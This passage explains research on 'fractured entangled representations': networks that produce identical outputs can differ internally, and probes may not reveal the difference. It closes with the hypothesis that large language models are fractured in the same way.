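
Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the matching halves of the skull, with several separate mechanisms, and entangled because these mechanisms interfere with things that should be independent. To check whether the trained network is just as orderly along other directions, as code B is, the researchers repeated the comparison with the main directions of variation in each layer and with random changes to many weights at once. The difference remained in both cases.

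Because the outputs match, a probe trained only on them would score the same for both networks. Decoding from the inner layers might not distinguish them either. In the code with one entry per kind of object, the colour of cubes and the colour of spheres are stored in different places, which is a simple form of fracture. A probe trained on all objects still scores 100 per cent, because it learns to read colour from both places. Training it on cubes and testing it on spheres reveals the split. Kumar and colleagues rely on pictures of units and on weight changes rather than decoding scores, so it is not known how much the two skull networks differ in what a probe could decode.

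*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) interprets the result to mean that two representations can be equivalent on all observed data and still behave differently when someone intervenes to change them. The difference may not matter to an engineer who only runs a finished network on familiar inputs, but it could matter a great deal to someone who wants to edit the network or train it further.

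It is unknown how far this applies to large models. Each of these networks draws a single picture, and Picbreeder visitors kept choosing pictures whose variations they liked, which probably favoured networks that change in orderly ways. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large language models are fractured too, citing examples such as GPT-3, whose success at adding up objects depended on what the objects were. They acknowledge that such signs are harder to find in larger models, but argue that the fractures could remain even when the answers are right.
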